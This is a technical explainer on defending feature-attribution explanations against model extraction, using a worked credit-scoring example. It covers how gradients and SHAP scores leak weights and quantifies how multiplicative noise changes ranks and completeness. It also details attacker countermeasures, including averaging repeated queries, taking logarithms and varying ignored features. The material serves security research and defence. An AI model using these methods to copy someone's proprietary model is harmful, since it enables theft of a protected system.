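# Multiplicative noise on feature-attribution scores as a defence against reverse-engineering a model

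## How attribution scores reveal a model

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by assigning each input feature an attribution score, a number that measures how much the feature contributed. A bank that assesses loan applications by computer might tell an applicant that income added 4 points to the result and savings added 2. Outsiders can use these scores to help copy the model. In model extraction, an attacker sends queries to a model that someone else runs and uses the answers either to work out its parameters or to train a copy, called a surrogate, to answer in the same way. One proposed defence, multiplicative noise, multiplies every score by a random factor with mean 1 before the bank releases it. To judge that defence, we need to know what attackers can learn from exact scores and how they obtain them.

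### What an attribution score measures

An attribution score is always a comparison between two inputs, even when the explanation mentions only one. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as a list of numbers, each giving one feature's contribution to the output at an input x relative to a second input x′. The paper calls x′ the baseline, but it is also commonly called the reference input. The baseline can be a black image for an image classifier, and the average applicant is a natural choice for a credit model.

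*Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, 2025) divides methods for computing attribution scores into perturbation methods, which alter or mask features and observe how the output changes, and backpropagation methods, which work backward through a neural network.

The simplest backpropagation method is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. It can miss a contribution entirely. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only reason the output is 1. Their method, integrated gradients, avoids this by averaging the gradient along the straight line from the reference input to x and multiplying by the distance between them.

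Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), described in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015), also runs backward from the output. It divides the output among the units of the last hidden layer, then among the units of the layer before, and so on down to the pixels, keeping the total the same at every layer. The paper calls the resulting numbers relevance scores.

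LIME and SHAP are perturbation methods. LIME generates many altered versions of the input, records the model's output for each, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to versions closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the scores. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, is based on the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. A feature's SHAP score is the change in the model's expected output when that feature's value becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could be revealed.

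Attribution methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that a score can be interpreted only alongside the choices behind it, such as the reference input. An attacker who wants to calculate with scores therefore has to know or guess which method produced them.

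One property matters more than the others for what follows. An attribution method has completeness if its scores add up to the model's output minus its output at the reference input:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = f(x) − f(x′)

An attribution method satisfies completeness if its feature scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), where f is the model, x is the input and x′ is the reference input. Integrated gradients has this property, and so does SHAP, with the average output in place of f(x′). LRP scores add up to f(x), as though the output at the reference were zero. Raw gradients do not add up to any particular quantity, and Lundberg and Lee show that LIME's usual settings do not guarantee completeness either. Sundararajan and colleagues consider completeness desirable when people use the output as a number rather than only to pick the top label. Their example is a model that estimates insurance premiums from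 credit features.

### A credit model that one explanation gives away

Suppose a bank scores applicants with a linear model of four features, each in standardised units:

f(x) = b + 2·income + 1·savings + 0.5·years in job + 0·years at address

The bank collects the fourth feature, but the model ignores it. Lundberg and Lee show that, for a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP score is its weight times the difference you get from its value minus its average. Integrated gradients gives the same result if the average applicant is the reference input. For example, an applicant's four features might be 2, 2, 2 and 3 units above their averages.

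| Feature | Weight | Distance from reference | Score | Score ÷ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Savings | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Years in job | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Years at address | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The scores add up to 7, which by completeness is how far the applicant's output is above the average applicant's. The applicant knows what they wrote on the form. If they also know the averages, they can divide each score by the feature's distance from its average to get the weight. The results, in the last column of the table, match the weights in the first column of numbers. If the bank also reports the output, the applicant can subtract the sum of the weighted features from it to get the intercept b, and so recover the whole model from a single query.

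The calculation assumes that the model is linear, that the scores are exact, that the attacker knows the reference input, and that no distance is zero. An attacker can easily get around the last two conditions. For two applications x and y, a feature's scores differ by wᵢ(xᵢ − yᵢ), where wᵢ is the feature's weight, because the reference value cancels out. A feature exactly at its average scores zero whatever its weight, but an attacker who chooses the input can move it away from the average. The zero in the last row is informative because, at a distance of 3, only a weight of zero produces it. Sundararajan and colleagues take it as an axiom that a feature the model does not depend on always scores zero.

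Dividing an integrated-gradients score by the feature's distance from its reference value recovers a model parameter only if the model is linear. In a nonlinear model, the result is the average slope between the reference input and the applicant. That slope still describes the model, but it is not one of the parameters, and it changes from one applicant to the next.

### From linear models to neural networks

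Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, asked how far this leak extends when the explanation is a gradient. Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CUTPURSE*, credit them with first showing that gradient explanations are enough to rebuild a linear model exactly. The gradient of a linear model is its list of weights at every input, so one query returns the weights without the need for a reference input. If the model turns its linear score into a probability p with the usual logistic curve, the gradient is the list of weights times p(1 − p), and an attacker who also sees p can divide by that factor. At p = 0.8, the credit model's gradient for income would be 0.32, and dividing by 0.16 recovers the weight of 2.

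Their main theorem concerns networks with one layer of h hidden rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit passes on a weighted sum of the inputs when the sum is positive and outputs zero otherwise, so it switches on at a flat boundary in the space of inputs. The network is linear between boundaries, and its gradient stays constant until an input crosses one, when it jumps by exactly that unit's contribution. The algorithm draws a random line through the input space and finds the jumps along it by binary search. It recovers the h units up to sign from the h jumps, then finds the signs by solving a set of linear equations in the network's outputs.

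An attacker who sees gradients needs on the order of h log h queries, regardless of the number of features d. With outputs alone, the attacker needs at least on the order of d·h queries. The saving is about what one would expect, because the network has dh + h parameters and each gradient provides d numbers.

The theorem assumes that the attacker may query any point and that each answer contains both the output and the gradient. It also assumes that the network has a single hidden layer without intercepts and that the attacker knows h. The weight vectors of the hidden units must be linearly independent, which rules out networks with more hidden units than features. The binary search also needs exact answers, since it checks only whether two gradients differ. If each answer had its own random error, any two gradients would differ and the search, as written, would find nothing useful.

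For realistic networks, Milli and colleagues instead trained a surrogate to match both the outputs and the gradients of the target, and compared it with a surrogate trained on the outputs alone. On MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, the surrogate of a convolutional network reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only the network's prediction. For a one-layer network, one gradient query was as effective as 784 prediction-only queries.

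The MNIST figures assume fairly favourable conditions for the attacker, who knew the target's architecture and drew queries from 10,000 genuine digit images. They measure accuracy against the true digits rather than fidelity, which is the share of inputs on which surrogate and original give the same answer. When the attacker had no digit images and sent random Gaussian pixels, 10 gradient queries still gave 84% accuracy, while 10,000 label queries gave 71%. The advantage of gradients was smaller for larger models. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, gradients cut the number of queries needed by a factor of 100 for the convolutional network but only by about 10 for the larger networks VGG11 and ResNet-18, and they helped very little when the attacker tried to rebuild VGG11 with a ResNet-18.

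A gradient query also returns much more data than a label query. Ten gradients of a 784-pixel image contain at least 7,840 numbers, so the hundredfold reduction in queries does not imply a similar reduction in information received. The reduction in queries matters in practice because a service that limits its users usually counts requests.

No experiment in the paper added noise to the released gradients. The closest one used SmoothGrad, which adds noise to copies of the input and averages the gradients at those copies. SmoothGrad made practically no difference to the attack, which shows that a smoothed explanation can leak as much as a raw one. It doesn't show what multiplying each score by a random factor would do.

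### Attacks that use only the ranking

Other attacks gain much less from the scores. Magara and colleagues examined Autolycus, an attack on models of tabular data that uses LIME and SHAP explanations to decide which feature to change in the next query. They replaced the explanation's ranking of features with a random choice and left the rest of the attack unchanged. Across six datasets and five types of model, the ranking gave no systematic advantage over random choice.

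LIME did help the attacker in another way. By default, it divides each continuous feature into bins and reports the edges of the bin containing the input's value. These edges raised fidelity by up to 41 percentage points because the attacker could use them to choose which values to try. But the edges are quartiles of the service's background data, so an attacker with a sample of similar data can compute nearly the same ones. Magara and colleagues built a version of the attack that does this and never requests an explanation. On models with continuous features, it beat the original Autolycus, which used LIME's bin edges, by 7.0 points. Their attacker saw class probabilities and knew the type of model, and they do not extend the finding to neural networks or to explainers other than LIME and SHAP in their default settings.

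This is consistent with the credit model. An attack by division uses the size of each score, so every error in a score directly affects the result. Autolycus uses only the order of the scores. Noise affects an attack of this kind only when a random factor swaps two features in the ranking, and the results of Magara and colleagues suggest that even then the attack may not lose much.

### What the owner hides and what the attacker sees

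Milli and colleagues list the reasons a company might have for keeping a model secret: the model has commercial value, people who know how it works can game it, and it may leak information about its training data. The bank may want to hide at least three different things. The first is the parameters, here the weights 2, 1, 0.5 and 0 and the intercept. The bank may care more about the decision logic, meaning which applicants the model accepts. A rival model with weights 20, 10, 5 and 0, and an intercept and cut-off ten times as large, makes the same decision on every application, although none of its non-zero weights matches the bank's. Or the bank may only want to hide which features the model uses. An outsider who learns that years at address never count has learned that secret without knowing any of the other weights.

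The number of queries an attacker needs depends on what the service returns. Suppose a bank uses a linear model with four features to assess applications. If it returns only "approved" or "declined", an attacker can start from one application of each kind and repeatedly halve the gap between them. Ten queries locate the decision border to within about a thousandth of the original distance. Four well-spread border points determine the whole border, so about forty queries give the approximate weights, up to a common factor that can't be recovered from the labels. If the bank returns exact outputs, the attacker can solve for the four weights and the intercept with five queries. If it returns an exact explanation as well, one query is enough.

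An attacker can extract a model without explanations. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) treats the exchange of inputs and outputs as the most direct channel. For a model as small as the bank's, the difference between five queries and one is hardly worth defending, and noise on the attribution scores protects nothing if the bank also releases the exact output. The difference in queries grows with the number of features.

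In *SoK*, a review of 25 studies of attacks through explanations, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) object to calling all such attackers "black-box", because the term covers both a service that returns a label and one that returns a full gradient, which gives away almost as much as the parameters would. They separate what the attacker knows about the model from what the interface discloses. They measure the harm explanations do as the attacker's success with the explanation minus the success without it, holding background knowledge and the number of queries fixed. The MNIST comparison comes close to this standard, since the two surrogates differed only in whether they had gradients to learn from. Many later studies also changed the query strategy or the surrogate.

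### How attackers obtain explanations

Oksuz and colleagues distinguish five routes by which an explanation reaches an attacker. In the first, which is the usual one in the 13 extraction studies they review, the attacker sends a query and the service returns the explanation. In the second, the attacker produces the explanation. If raising income by one unit raises the credit model's exact output by 2, the attacker learns the weight of income without any help from the bank. One of the reviewed attacks, XaMEA, works on image models that return no explanations at all. In the third, someone shares, leaks or steals a report that the service wrote for a legitimate customer. In the fourth, the attacker has privileged access to quantities that normally stay with the developers. In the fifth, the owner publishes a simplified model of the whole system as an explanation, and limiting queries can then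 no longer help.

Noise on released scores affects the first of these routes, and the third if the bank also sends its customers the noisy version. It does not affect explanations that attackers compute from exact outputs, developers' access to the true scores, or a simplified model already in circulation. Even for the first route, the evidence that noise helps is weaker than it looks because, as Oksuz and colleagues point out, researchers often test altered explanations against an attacker who does not adapt, while a real attacker can query the model repeatedly and combine the noisy answers.

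## Multiplying a credit model's scores by random factors

An applicant who divides each score by a known distance gets the bank's weights only because the scores are exact. The bank can keep explaining its decisions and still spoil the division by releasing scores that are somewhat wrong. Multiplicative noise makes each error proportional to the score. For a score R, the bank draws a random number ε from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and releases

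R′ = R(1 + σε)

The noise level σ is the standard deviation of the factor 1 + σε, so at σ = 0.3 a typical error is 30% of the score. Because the factor has mean 1, the released scores are right on average. Each feature gets its own independent draw of ε.

This is the Gaussian form of the scheme. Its factor can be negative, and a bank that wants to rule that out can use the log-normal form instead:

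R′ = R · exp(sε − s²/2), with s² = ln(1 + σ²)

An exponential is always positive. The s²/2 term is needed because exp(sε) alone has mean exp(s²/2), which is more than 1 and would inflate every score on average. This choice of s gives the factor a standard deviation of exactly σ, so the two forms can be compared at the same noise level. However, log-normal factors are skewed. At σ = 1, about two-thirds are below 1, and a few very large ones bring the mean back up to 1.

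The bank also has to decide when to draw the random factors. It can use fresh noise, drawn for every answer, or fixed noise, which stays the same either for a feature across all answers or for an input each time it is repeated. The choice makes no difference to a single explanation, but it matters a great deal to an attacker who can repeat a query and average the answers.

### From income records to attribution scores

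Statistical agencies were multiplying confidential figures by random factors years before LRP or SHAP existed. Kim and Winkler (2003), in *Multiplicative Noise for Masking Continuous Data*, describe how the US Energy Information Administration once masked its heating and cooling degree days, which measure how much heating or cooling the weather requires. The agency multiplied each figure by a normal random number with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.15, truncated so that it differed from 1 by at least 0.01 and at most 0.6. The lower limit ensured that every figure changed, and the upper limit kept every factor positive. Kim and Winkler credit Hwang, among others, with conjecturing in 1986 that multiplicative noise might sometimes suit income data better than additive noise, whose typical size doesn't depend on the figure.

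Kim and Winkler tried the agency's scheme on income fields from 59,315 tax records. The mean wage moved only from 23,799 to 23,821, although a typical entry changed by about 15%. Their second scheme adds normal noise to the logarithm of each entry, which is the same as multiplying the entry by a log-normal factor. They did not centre these factors on 1, but told users to divide the masked mean by exp(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the normal noise. Many entries were zero, which has no logarithm, so they added 1 to every entry before masking.

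An agency uses the noise to hide individual records while still letting researchers recover means and variances. *Statistical Properties of Multiplicative Noise Masking for Confidentiality Protection* (2010), another Census Bureau report, studies how random factors affect both data quality and disclosure risk. A bank wants to hide its weights, which are the same in every answer. Its defence is therefore weaker if the errors cancel out over many records, as the agency wants them to.

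It is harder to say who first suggested doing this to attribution scores. The patents on LRP are an obvious place to look, since they cover relevance scores and date from almost the start of the method. The European Patent Office's *Relevance Score Assignment for Artificial Neural Network* (2021) records an application of 20 March 2015 and a grant on 28 July 2021. The American application, *Relevance Score Assignment for Artificial Neural Networks* (Bach, Samek and colleagues, 2018), lists credit decisions among the uses and mentions the German credit bureau Schufa. It also allows a random value to replace one of the "messages", the portions of relevance that one unit of the network passes back to another. But this happens while the scores are still being computed, and it replaces a value, whereas the bank's scheme would multiply one. The passage gives no reason for the step and does not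 mention copying.

Other patents do use noise against reverse engineering, but they apply it to the model's output. Google's patent *Reverse engineering circumvention of spam detection algorithms* (Grundman, 2013) adds noise to the spam score of a business listing. *Machine Learning Model Score Obfuscation Using Step Function, Position-Dependent Noise* (Buckingham and Beveridge, 2021), from the security company Cylance, does something similar.

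Related research on explanations adds noise to attribution scores, but usually to protect something other than the model. *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy* (Patel, Shokri and Zick, 2020) designs noisy feature-based explanations to protect the people in the data and does not consider protecting the model. *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Dara and colleagues, 2025) names multiplicative noise as one of the classical techniques, but its experiments test attribute inference, in which someone guesses a person's sensitive characteristics from an explanation. The nearest test is in *AUTOLYCUS* (2023), which does concern model extraction, but it adds noise to SHAP scores and to the feature boundaries in LIME explanations.

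There seems to be no published proposal or test of this exact scheme, in which a service multiplies its attribution scores by random factors with mean 1 to prevent copying, though that is hard to prove, particularly among patents. The probabilities below are therefore calculated from the credit model, with an independent factor for each feature, and not measured in experiments.

### What happens to the scores 4, 2, 1 and 0

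The applicant from the earlier example had scores of 4 for income, 2 for savings, 1 for years in job and 0 for years at address. Suppose the bank uses Gaussian factors and happens to draw ε = −0.9, 0.7, −0.4 and 1.2. The same four draws give different explanations at different noise levels:

| Feature | Exact score | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 4 | 2.92 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
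| Savings | 2 | 2.42 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Years in job | 1 | 0.88 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Years at address | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 7 | 6.22 | 5.7 | 4.4 |

At σ = 0.5, the applicant would be wrongly told that savings counted most. An attacker who divided the income score by its distance of 2 would get a weight of 1.1 instead of 2. The weight always has the same relative error as the score, because dividing by a known number doesn't change that error.

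The score for years at address stays at zero, since zero times any factor is zero. An attacker who sets that feature to a value other than its average can learn from a single answer, at any noise level, that the model ignores it. Multiplicative noise therefore does nothing to hide which features the bank's model uses. It also does little to disguise features that the model barely uses. At σ = 0.5, a score of 0.01 typically comes out between 0.005 and 0.015, which is still clearly different from zero and clearly much smaller than 4.

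**Signs.** Log-normal factors keep the sign of every score. A Gaussian factor reverses the sign when 1 + σε is negative, that is, when ε is below −1/σ. The probability of this is Φ(−1/σ), where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal number is below z. This probability is 0.04% at σ = 0.3, 2.3% at σ = 0.5 and 16% at σ = 1. With the three non-zero scores here, the chance that at least one is reversed is about 7% at σ = 0.5 and 40% at σ = 1. This is a bad error for applicants, who could be told that a high income counted against them. Truncating the factors, as the energy agency did, can also prevent reversals, but it gives an attacker firm limits on the true score. If every factor lies between 0.4 and 1.6, a released score of 4 means that the true score is between 2.5 and 10.

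**Ranks.** Take two features with positive scores a and b, where a is the larger. Under Gaussian noise the difference between their released scores is

a(1 + σε₁) − b(1 + σε₂)

which is normally distributed with mean a − b and standard deviation σ√(a² + b²). The features change places when the difference is negative, and the probability of that is

Φ(−(a − b) / (σ√(a² + b²)))

The result depends only on the ratio of the two scores, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. If a is twice b, the fraction in the brackets is −1/(σ√5). This applies both to income against savings and to savings against years in job.

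For log-normal factors, comparing logarithms shows that the released scores swap order with probability Φ(−ln(a/b) / (s√2)). When one score is twice the other, the probability is about 5%, 15% and 28% at the three noise levels, slightly less than the Gaussian figures in the table below.

| Result under Gaussian factors | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature falls below one with half its score | 7% | 19% | 33% |
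| A feature falls below one with a quarter of its score | 0.8% | 7% | 23% |
| Income has the highest released score | 93% | 81% | 64% |
| All four features are in the right order | 86% | 62% | 31% |

These percentages are shares of answers if the bank draws fresh noise for each answer. If it instead draws one factor for each feature and keeps it, then at σ = 0.5 it has a 19% chance of drawing a pair that reverses the order of income and savings for every applicant whose income score is twice their savings score.

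Independent errors also break completeness. The sum in the example stays at 7 on average, but its standard deviation is σ√(4² + 2² + 1²), or about 4.6σ. A typical error is therefore 1.4 at σ = 0.3, 2.3 at σ = 0.5 and 4.6 at σ = 1. For comparison, one claim in the LRP application, in its simplest version, requires the scores to sum to within 5% of the relevance derived from the output. At σ = 0.3, the noisy credit scores would meet that tolerance in only about 20% of answers.

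The bank could restore the correct total by rescaling. If the noisy scores add up to 5.7 instead of 7, it multiplies each of them by 7/5.7. The ratios between scores stay as wrong as before, so savings would still appear ahead of income. With Gaussian factors at σ = 1, the noisy total is also negative in about 6% of answers, and rescaling then reverses the sign of every score. Statisticians face a similar difficulty. The tax records that Kim and Winkler masked include both total income and several of its components, and separate factors would make the components disagree with the total. *Multiplicative noise for masking numerical microdata with constraints* (Oganian, 2011) covers records that must satisfy this kind of condition.

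### How additive noise differs

Additive noise gives every score an error of the same typical size. If the bank adds a normal random number with standard deviation 1 to each score, the savings score is as uncertain as it would be under multiplicative noise at σ = 0.5. The other three features come out quite differently:

| | Multiplicative, σ = 0.5 | Additive, standard deviation 1 |
|---|---|---|
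| Typical error for income (4) | 2 | 1 |
| Typical error for savings (2) | 1 | 1 |
| Typical error for years in job (1) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Typical error for years at address (0) | 0 | 1 |
| Income falls below savings | 19% | 8% |
| Savings falls below years in job | 19% | 24% |
| Years in job falls below years at address | 2% | 24% |

Additive noise hides which feature is unused. A released score of 0.7 for years at address could easily belong to a feature that the model uses a little, and in almost a quarter of answers the unused feature outranks one the model uses. However, the noise distorts small scores the most, because an error of 1 is as large as a true value of 1. The income score, from which an attacker can learn the most about how the model works, is off by only 25%.

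An attacker can reduce that 25% error without repeating a query by submitting an income 20 units above average instead of 2. The score rises from 4 to 40 while the additive error stays at 1. Dividing by 20 then gives the weight of 2 with a typical error of 0.05, or 2.5%. Under multiplicative noise, the error grows in proportion to the score, so the attacker gains nothing by exaggerating the income. This may be the best argument for multiplicative noise, but it is weaker in practice because a bank can reject absurd applications, and because in a nonlinear model an input far from the average reveals the average slope over a wide range instead of a parameter.

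A bank that wanted to hide both large weights and unused features could combine the two kinds of noise. The constant that Kim and Winkler added to their data has this effect. Once a zero entry has become 1, a random factor turns it into a random number around 1, and it no longer gives itself away. For scores the general version is

(R + c) · F − c = R · F + c(F − 1)

where F is the random factor and c is the constant. The first term on the right is multiplicative noise. The second is noise of the same typical size for every feature, and it is still there when R is zero. The two parts are not independent, since they share the same F, and whoever sets c has to decide how much damage to the small scores is acceptable.

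For explanation methods without adjustable settings, *DeepLeak* (2026) limits the largest scores, sets those below a threshold to zero and then adds Gaussian noise. This is meant to stop outsiders from finding out whose data trained the model. But setting small scores to zero would also help the bank here, because if weakly used features get a zero too, a zero no longer proves that the model ignores the feature.

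### Measuring what is left for the honest user

Researchers usually judge an altered explanation by comparing it with the exact explanation or by testing whether it still describes the model's behaviour.

Rank agreement is a comparison of the first kind. One common measure, Kendall's rank correlation, is the share of feature pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. The four credit features form six pairs. Under Gaussian factors, the average correlation with the exact ranking is 0.95 for σ = 0.3, 0.83 for σ = 0.5 and 0.55 for σ = 1. Even 0.55 is not clearly poor by the field's standards, since it is above the median that Sarpong and Commey cite for agreement between attribution methods, though that median comes from other models and perhaps another rank measure.

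Rank agreement treats all pairs of features alike, but most readers care about the top of the list. Top-feature overlap is the share of the top k features that appear in both the exact and the noisy explanation, regardless of order. With k = 2, the exact list is income and savings, and at σ = 0.5 the noisy top two are the same features in about 76% of answers.

The second kind of test measures faithfulness, or how well an explanation reflects what the model computes. In a deletion test, the researcher replaces features with their reference values one at a time, starting with the highest score, and records the output after each step. If the explanation is faithful, the output should drop quickly. In the credit model, the applicant starts 7 points above the average applicant. Deleting income, then savings, then years in job reduces the difference to 3, 1 and 0. If the noise ranks savings above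 income, the sequence is 5, 1 and 0, and this slower drop shows that the ranking is wrong.

The deletion test doesn't use the exact explanation as its standard, which is an advantage because that explanation may itself be misleading. But the test uses the scores only to decide the order of deletion, so scores of 4, 2, 1 and 0 get the same result as scores of 400, 2, 1 and 0. A noisy explanation can therefore pass even if every score is wrong by half, as long as the order is unchanged. The test also tends to favour multiplicative noise over additive noise. Multiplicative noise leaves an unused feature's score at zero, so that feature seldom moves ahead of one that raised the output, whereas additive noise regularly leads the test to use a step deleting a feature that has no effect.

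How much noise is acceptable depends on what the reader wants to do with the explanation. Naming the main reason can tolerate the most noise. The applicant correctly learns that income helped most in 93% of answers at σ = 0.3 and in 81% at σ = 0.5. Mistakes are most common when two scores are close, and these do the least harm because neither feature was clearly the main reason. Two scores that differ by only 10% change places in 41% of answers even at σ = 0.3. It is unclear whether a regulator would accept a wrong main reason in about one letter out of five, the error rate at σ = 0.5.

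The same tolerance helps some attackers. The Autolycus attack that Magara and colleagues examined uses only the order of the scores, so if the noise is low enough that applicants still get the right main reason, the attacker also learns the right feature to change.

Comparisons of size are much less reliable, because a ratio is affected by the errors in both scores. Income really counted twice as much as savings. Under log-normal factors, the ratio between the released scores lies between 1.3 and 3.0 in about two-thirds of answers at σ = 0.3. At σ = 0.5 the range is 1.0 to 3.9, so the applicant can hardly tell whether income mattered about as much as savings or four times as much. The noise also makes advice based on the scores unreliable. Suppose an applicant needs one more point and plans to save more. Dividing the released savings score of 2.7 in the example by its distance of 2 gives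 1.35 points per unit of savings. The applicant would therefore save an extra 0.74 units, gain only 0.74 points, and be turned down again.

Auditing one decision is harder still. With exact scores, an auditor can check their total against the model's output. With noise at σ = 0.5, a discrepancy of 2.3 points on a total of 7 is unremarkable, so this check could miss a mistake in the explanation software or a bank's understatement of an awkward feature. It is easier to confirm that the model ignores a forbidden feature, because a true score of zero stays zero in every explanation.

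Auditing many decisions together is easier if the bank uses fresh noise. Averaging over 1,000 applicants with similar scores reduces a typical error of 50% to about 1.6%, so the auditor can see how much weight the bank generally gives to income. With a fixed factor for each feature, the average would be as wrong as any single score. However, anyone else who can collect enough explanations can average out fresh noise too.

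## Recovering the credit model from its noisy scores

Fresh noise protects a single explanation much better than it protects the model. If an attacker sends the same application n times and averages the released scores, the errors partly cancel, and the relative error of each score falls from σ to σ/√n. Dividing the averages by the feature distances gives the weights with the same relative error. An attacker who wants a relative error of e therefore needs about (σ/e)² answers. These counts and the other figures for the credit model in this section come from arithmetic on its four weights, not from experiments.

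| Error in each weight | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 answers | 25 | 100 |
| 5% | 36 | 100 | 400 |
| 1% | 900 | 2,500 | 10,000 |

At σ = 0.5, 100 answers give an income weight of 2 ± 0.1, and 2,500 answers reduce the error to 0.02. Every answer contains all four scores, so the attacker doesn't need separate queries for each feature. The attacker can find out whether the noise is redrawn for each answer by sending the same application twice.

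An attacker needs far fewer answers to copy the bank's decisions than to recover its weights precisely, so the noise protects the decisions less well. Suppose the applicants' features are independent and normally distributed, and the bank accepts everyone who scores above the average applicant. At σ = 0.5, weights estimated from a single noisy answer then reproduce the bank's decision for roughly 90% of applicants, and weights from 100 answers do so for about 99%. Part of this agreement has little to do with the scores, since a copy that weights income, savings and years in job equally already matches the bank on 84% of applicants.

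Averaging also works against noise on a model's outputs. Grana (2020), in *Perturbing Inputs to Prevent Model Stealing*, points out that if a service adds normally distributed noise with mean zero to its outputs, an attacker can still learn the model's parameters by sending enough queries. *AUTOLYCUS* makes a similar prediction for noise on SHAP scores.

*Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2020) turns the idea into a full attack on noisy predictions. For a linear model with n features, the attacker chooses n + 1 independent queries, sends each one r times, averages the answers and solves the resulting linear equations. On the credit model, sending each query 100 times would take 500 queries in total, because each answer contains one number instead of four.

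The attacker does not need to know the noise level. The attacker starts by sending two copies of each query, estimates the noise from the spread of the answers, and calculates a 95% confidence interval for the true value. If the interval is too wide, the attacker doubles the number of copies, r, and tries again. With noisy credit scores at σ = 0.5, an attacker who wants the interval to extend no more than 10% either side would typically stop at 128 repeats.

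Yan and colleagues tried the attack on a defence that randomly flips yes-or-no answers close to the decision boundary. According to its formula, the defence flips about 16% of those answers at the setting they used. On four datasets with 5 to 112 features, the copied logistic regressions and small neural networks still agreed with the originals on more than 80% of test inputs.

### Taking logarithms

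If the bank uses log-normal factors, the attacker can do slightly better by averaging logarithms. For a positive score,

ln R′ = ln R + sε − s²/2

Taking the logarithm turns the multiplicative noise into additive noise, sε, which has the same typical size for every score. The attacker can then apply methods for removing additive noise, such as image-smoothing filters, to the logarithms. For a negative score, the attacker takes the logarithm of its absolute value and restores the minus sign afterwards, since log-normal factors never change the sign.

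The average of the logarithms tends to ln R − s²/2. Exponentiating it gives a score that is too low by a factor of exp(−s²/2), which equals 1/√(1 + σ²). The shortfall is 4% at σ = 0.3, 11% at σ = 0.5 and 29% at σ = 1, and more repeats do not reduce it. To correct this, the attacker has to multiply the result by √(1 + σ²). An attacker who doesn't know σ can estimate s from the spread of the logarithms. The correction is the same for every feature, so an attacker who only wants the ratios between the weights doesn't need it.

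After the correction, the relative error is about s/√n instead of σ/√n. Since s is smaller than σ, an attacker who knows σ needs about 2,230 answers instead of 2,500 to reach 1% error at σ = 0.5, and about 6,900 instead of 10,000 at σ = 1.

### Noise that repeats with the input

The bank can make it useless to submit the same application repeatedly by computing the random factors from the application and a secret key, so that it always gets the same noisy scores. *ADAGE* (2025), which defends models of graph data by adding noise to their answers, suggests this as an extension against attackers who average repeated answers.

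But the attacker can change the application. Suppose three applicants have incomes 1, 2 and 3 units above the average, so their exact income scores are 2, 4 and 6. If the bank's factors for them are 0.55, 1.35 and 0.8, it releases 1.1, 5.4 and 4.8. Dividing these by 1, 2 and 3 gives 1.1, 2.7 and 1.6, which average 1.8. With 100 different applications, the error at σ = 0.5 is again 5%. For a linear model, then, fixing the noise in this way doesn't increase the number of queries the attacker needs, as long as the bank accepts enough different applications.

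Averaging the ratios works better for the attacker than fitting a line by ordinary least squares, because least squares gives the most influence to the largest scores, which also have the largest errors. But an attacker who doesn't know the average income can use a fitted line to estimate it, because the noisy scores still follow a straight line on average, and that line crosses zero at the average income.

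The attacker can use years at address as a shortcut, since they already know from its score of zero that the model ignores it. Changing this feature does not change the other exact scores but produces new random factors, so the attacker can average the results as if they came from repeated queries of the same input. This works even if the model is nonlinear. The bank can prevent this by computing the factors only from the features the model uses.

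*QUEEN* (2024) tests several attacks of this general kind, though on altered predictions rather than explanations. One averages the answers to different altered versions of the same image. Another samples points near an input and uses a statistical estimate to recover the original output.

In a nonlinear model, the neighbours of an input have different true scores, and averaging mixes them together. Suppose the income score is the square of the distance from the average, so an applicant 2 units above it still scores 4. The form accepts income in steps of 0.1 units, and the bank has one fixed factor for each step. The attacker estimates the score of 4 by averaging all the steps within a certain distance of the applicant. At σ = 0.5, the errors are:

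| Furthest neighbour | Inputs averaged | Error from noise | Error from curvature | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 0.3 | 7 | 0.78 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| 0.7 | 15 | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 21 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 41 | 0.57 | 1.40 | 1.51 |

Averaging more neighbours reduces the error up to a distance of about 0.7. Beyond that, the differences between their true scores add more error than the extra answers remove. If the form accepted income in much finer steps, the attacker could find many close neighbours, and the curvature would add little error. The attacker can also fit a curve to the noisy scores instead of averaging them. In this example a parabola would remove the curvature error altogether.

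### One hidden factor for each feature

The bank can go further by choosing one factor per feature and using it in every answer to every applicant. Suppose the factors for income, savings and years in job are 0.55, 1.35 and 0.8. The weights then always appear to be 1.1, 1.35 and 0.4, and averaging does not change them. A copy with these weights would make the same decision as the bank for about 87% of applicants.

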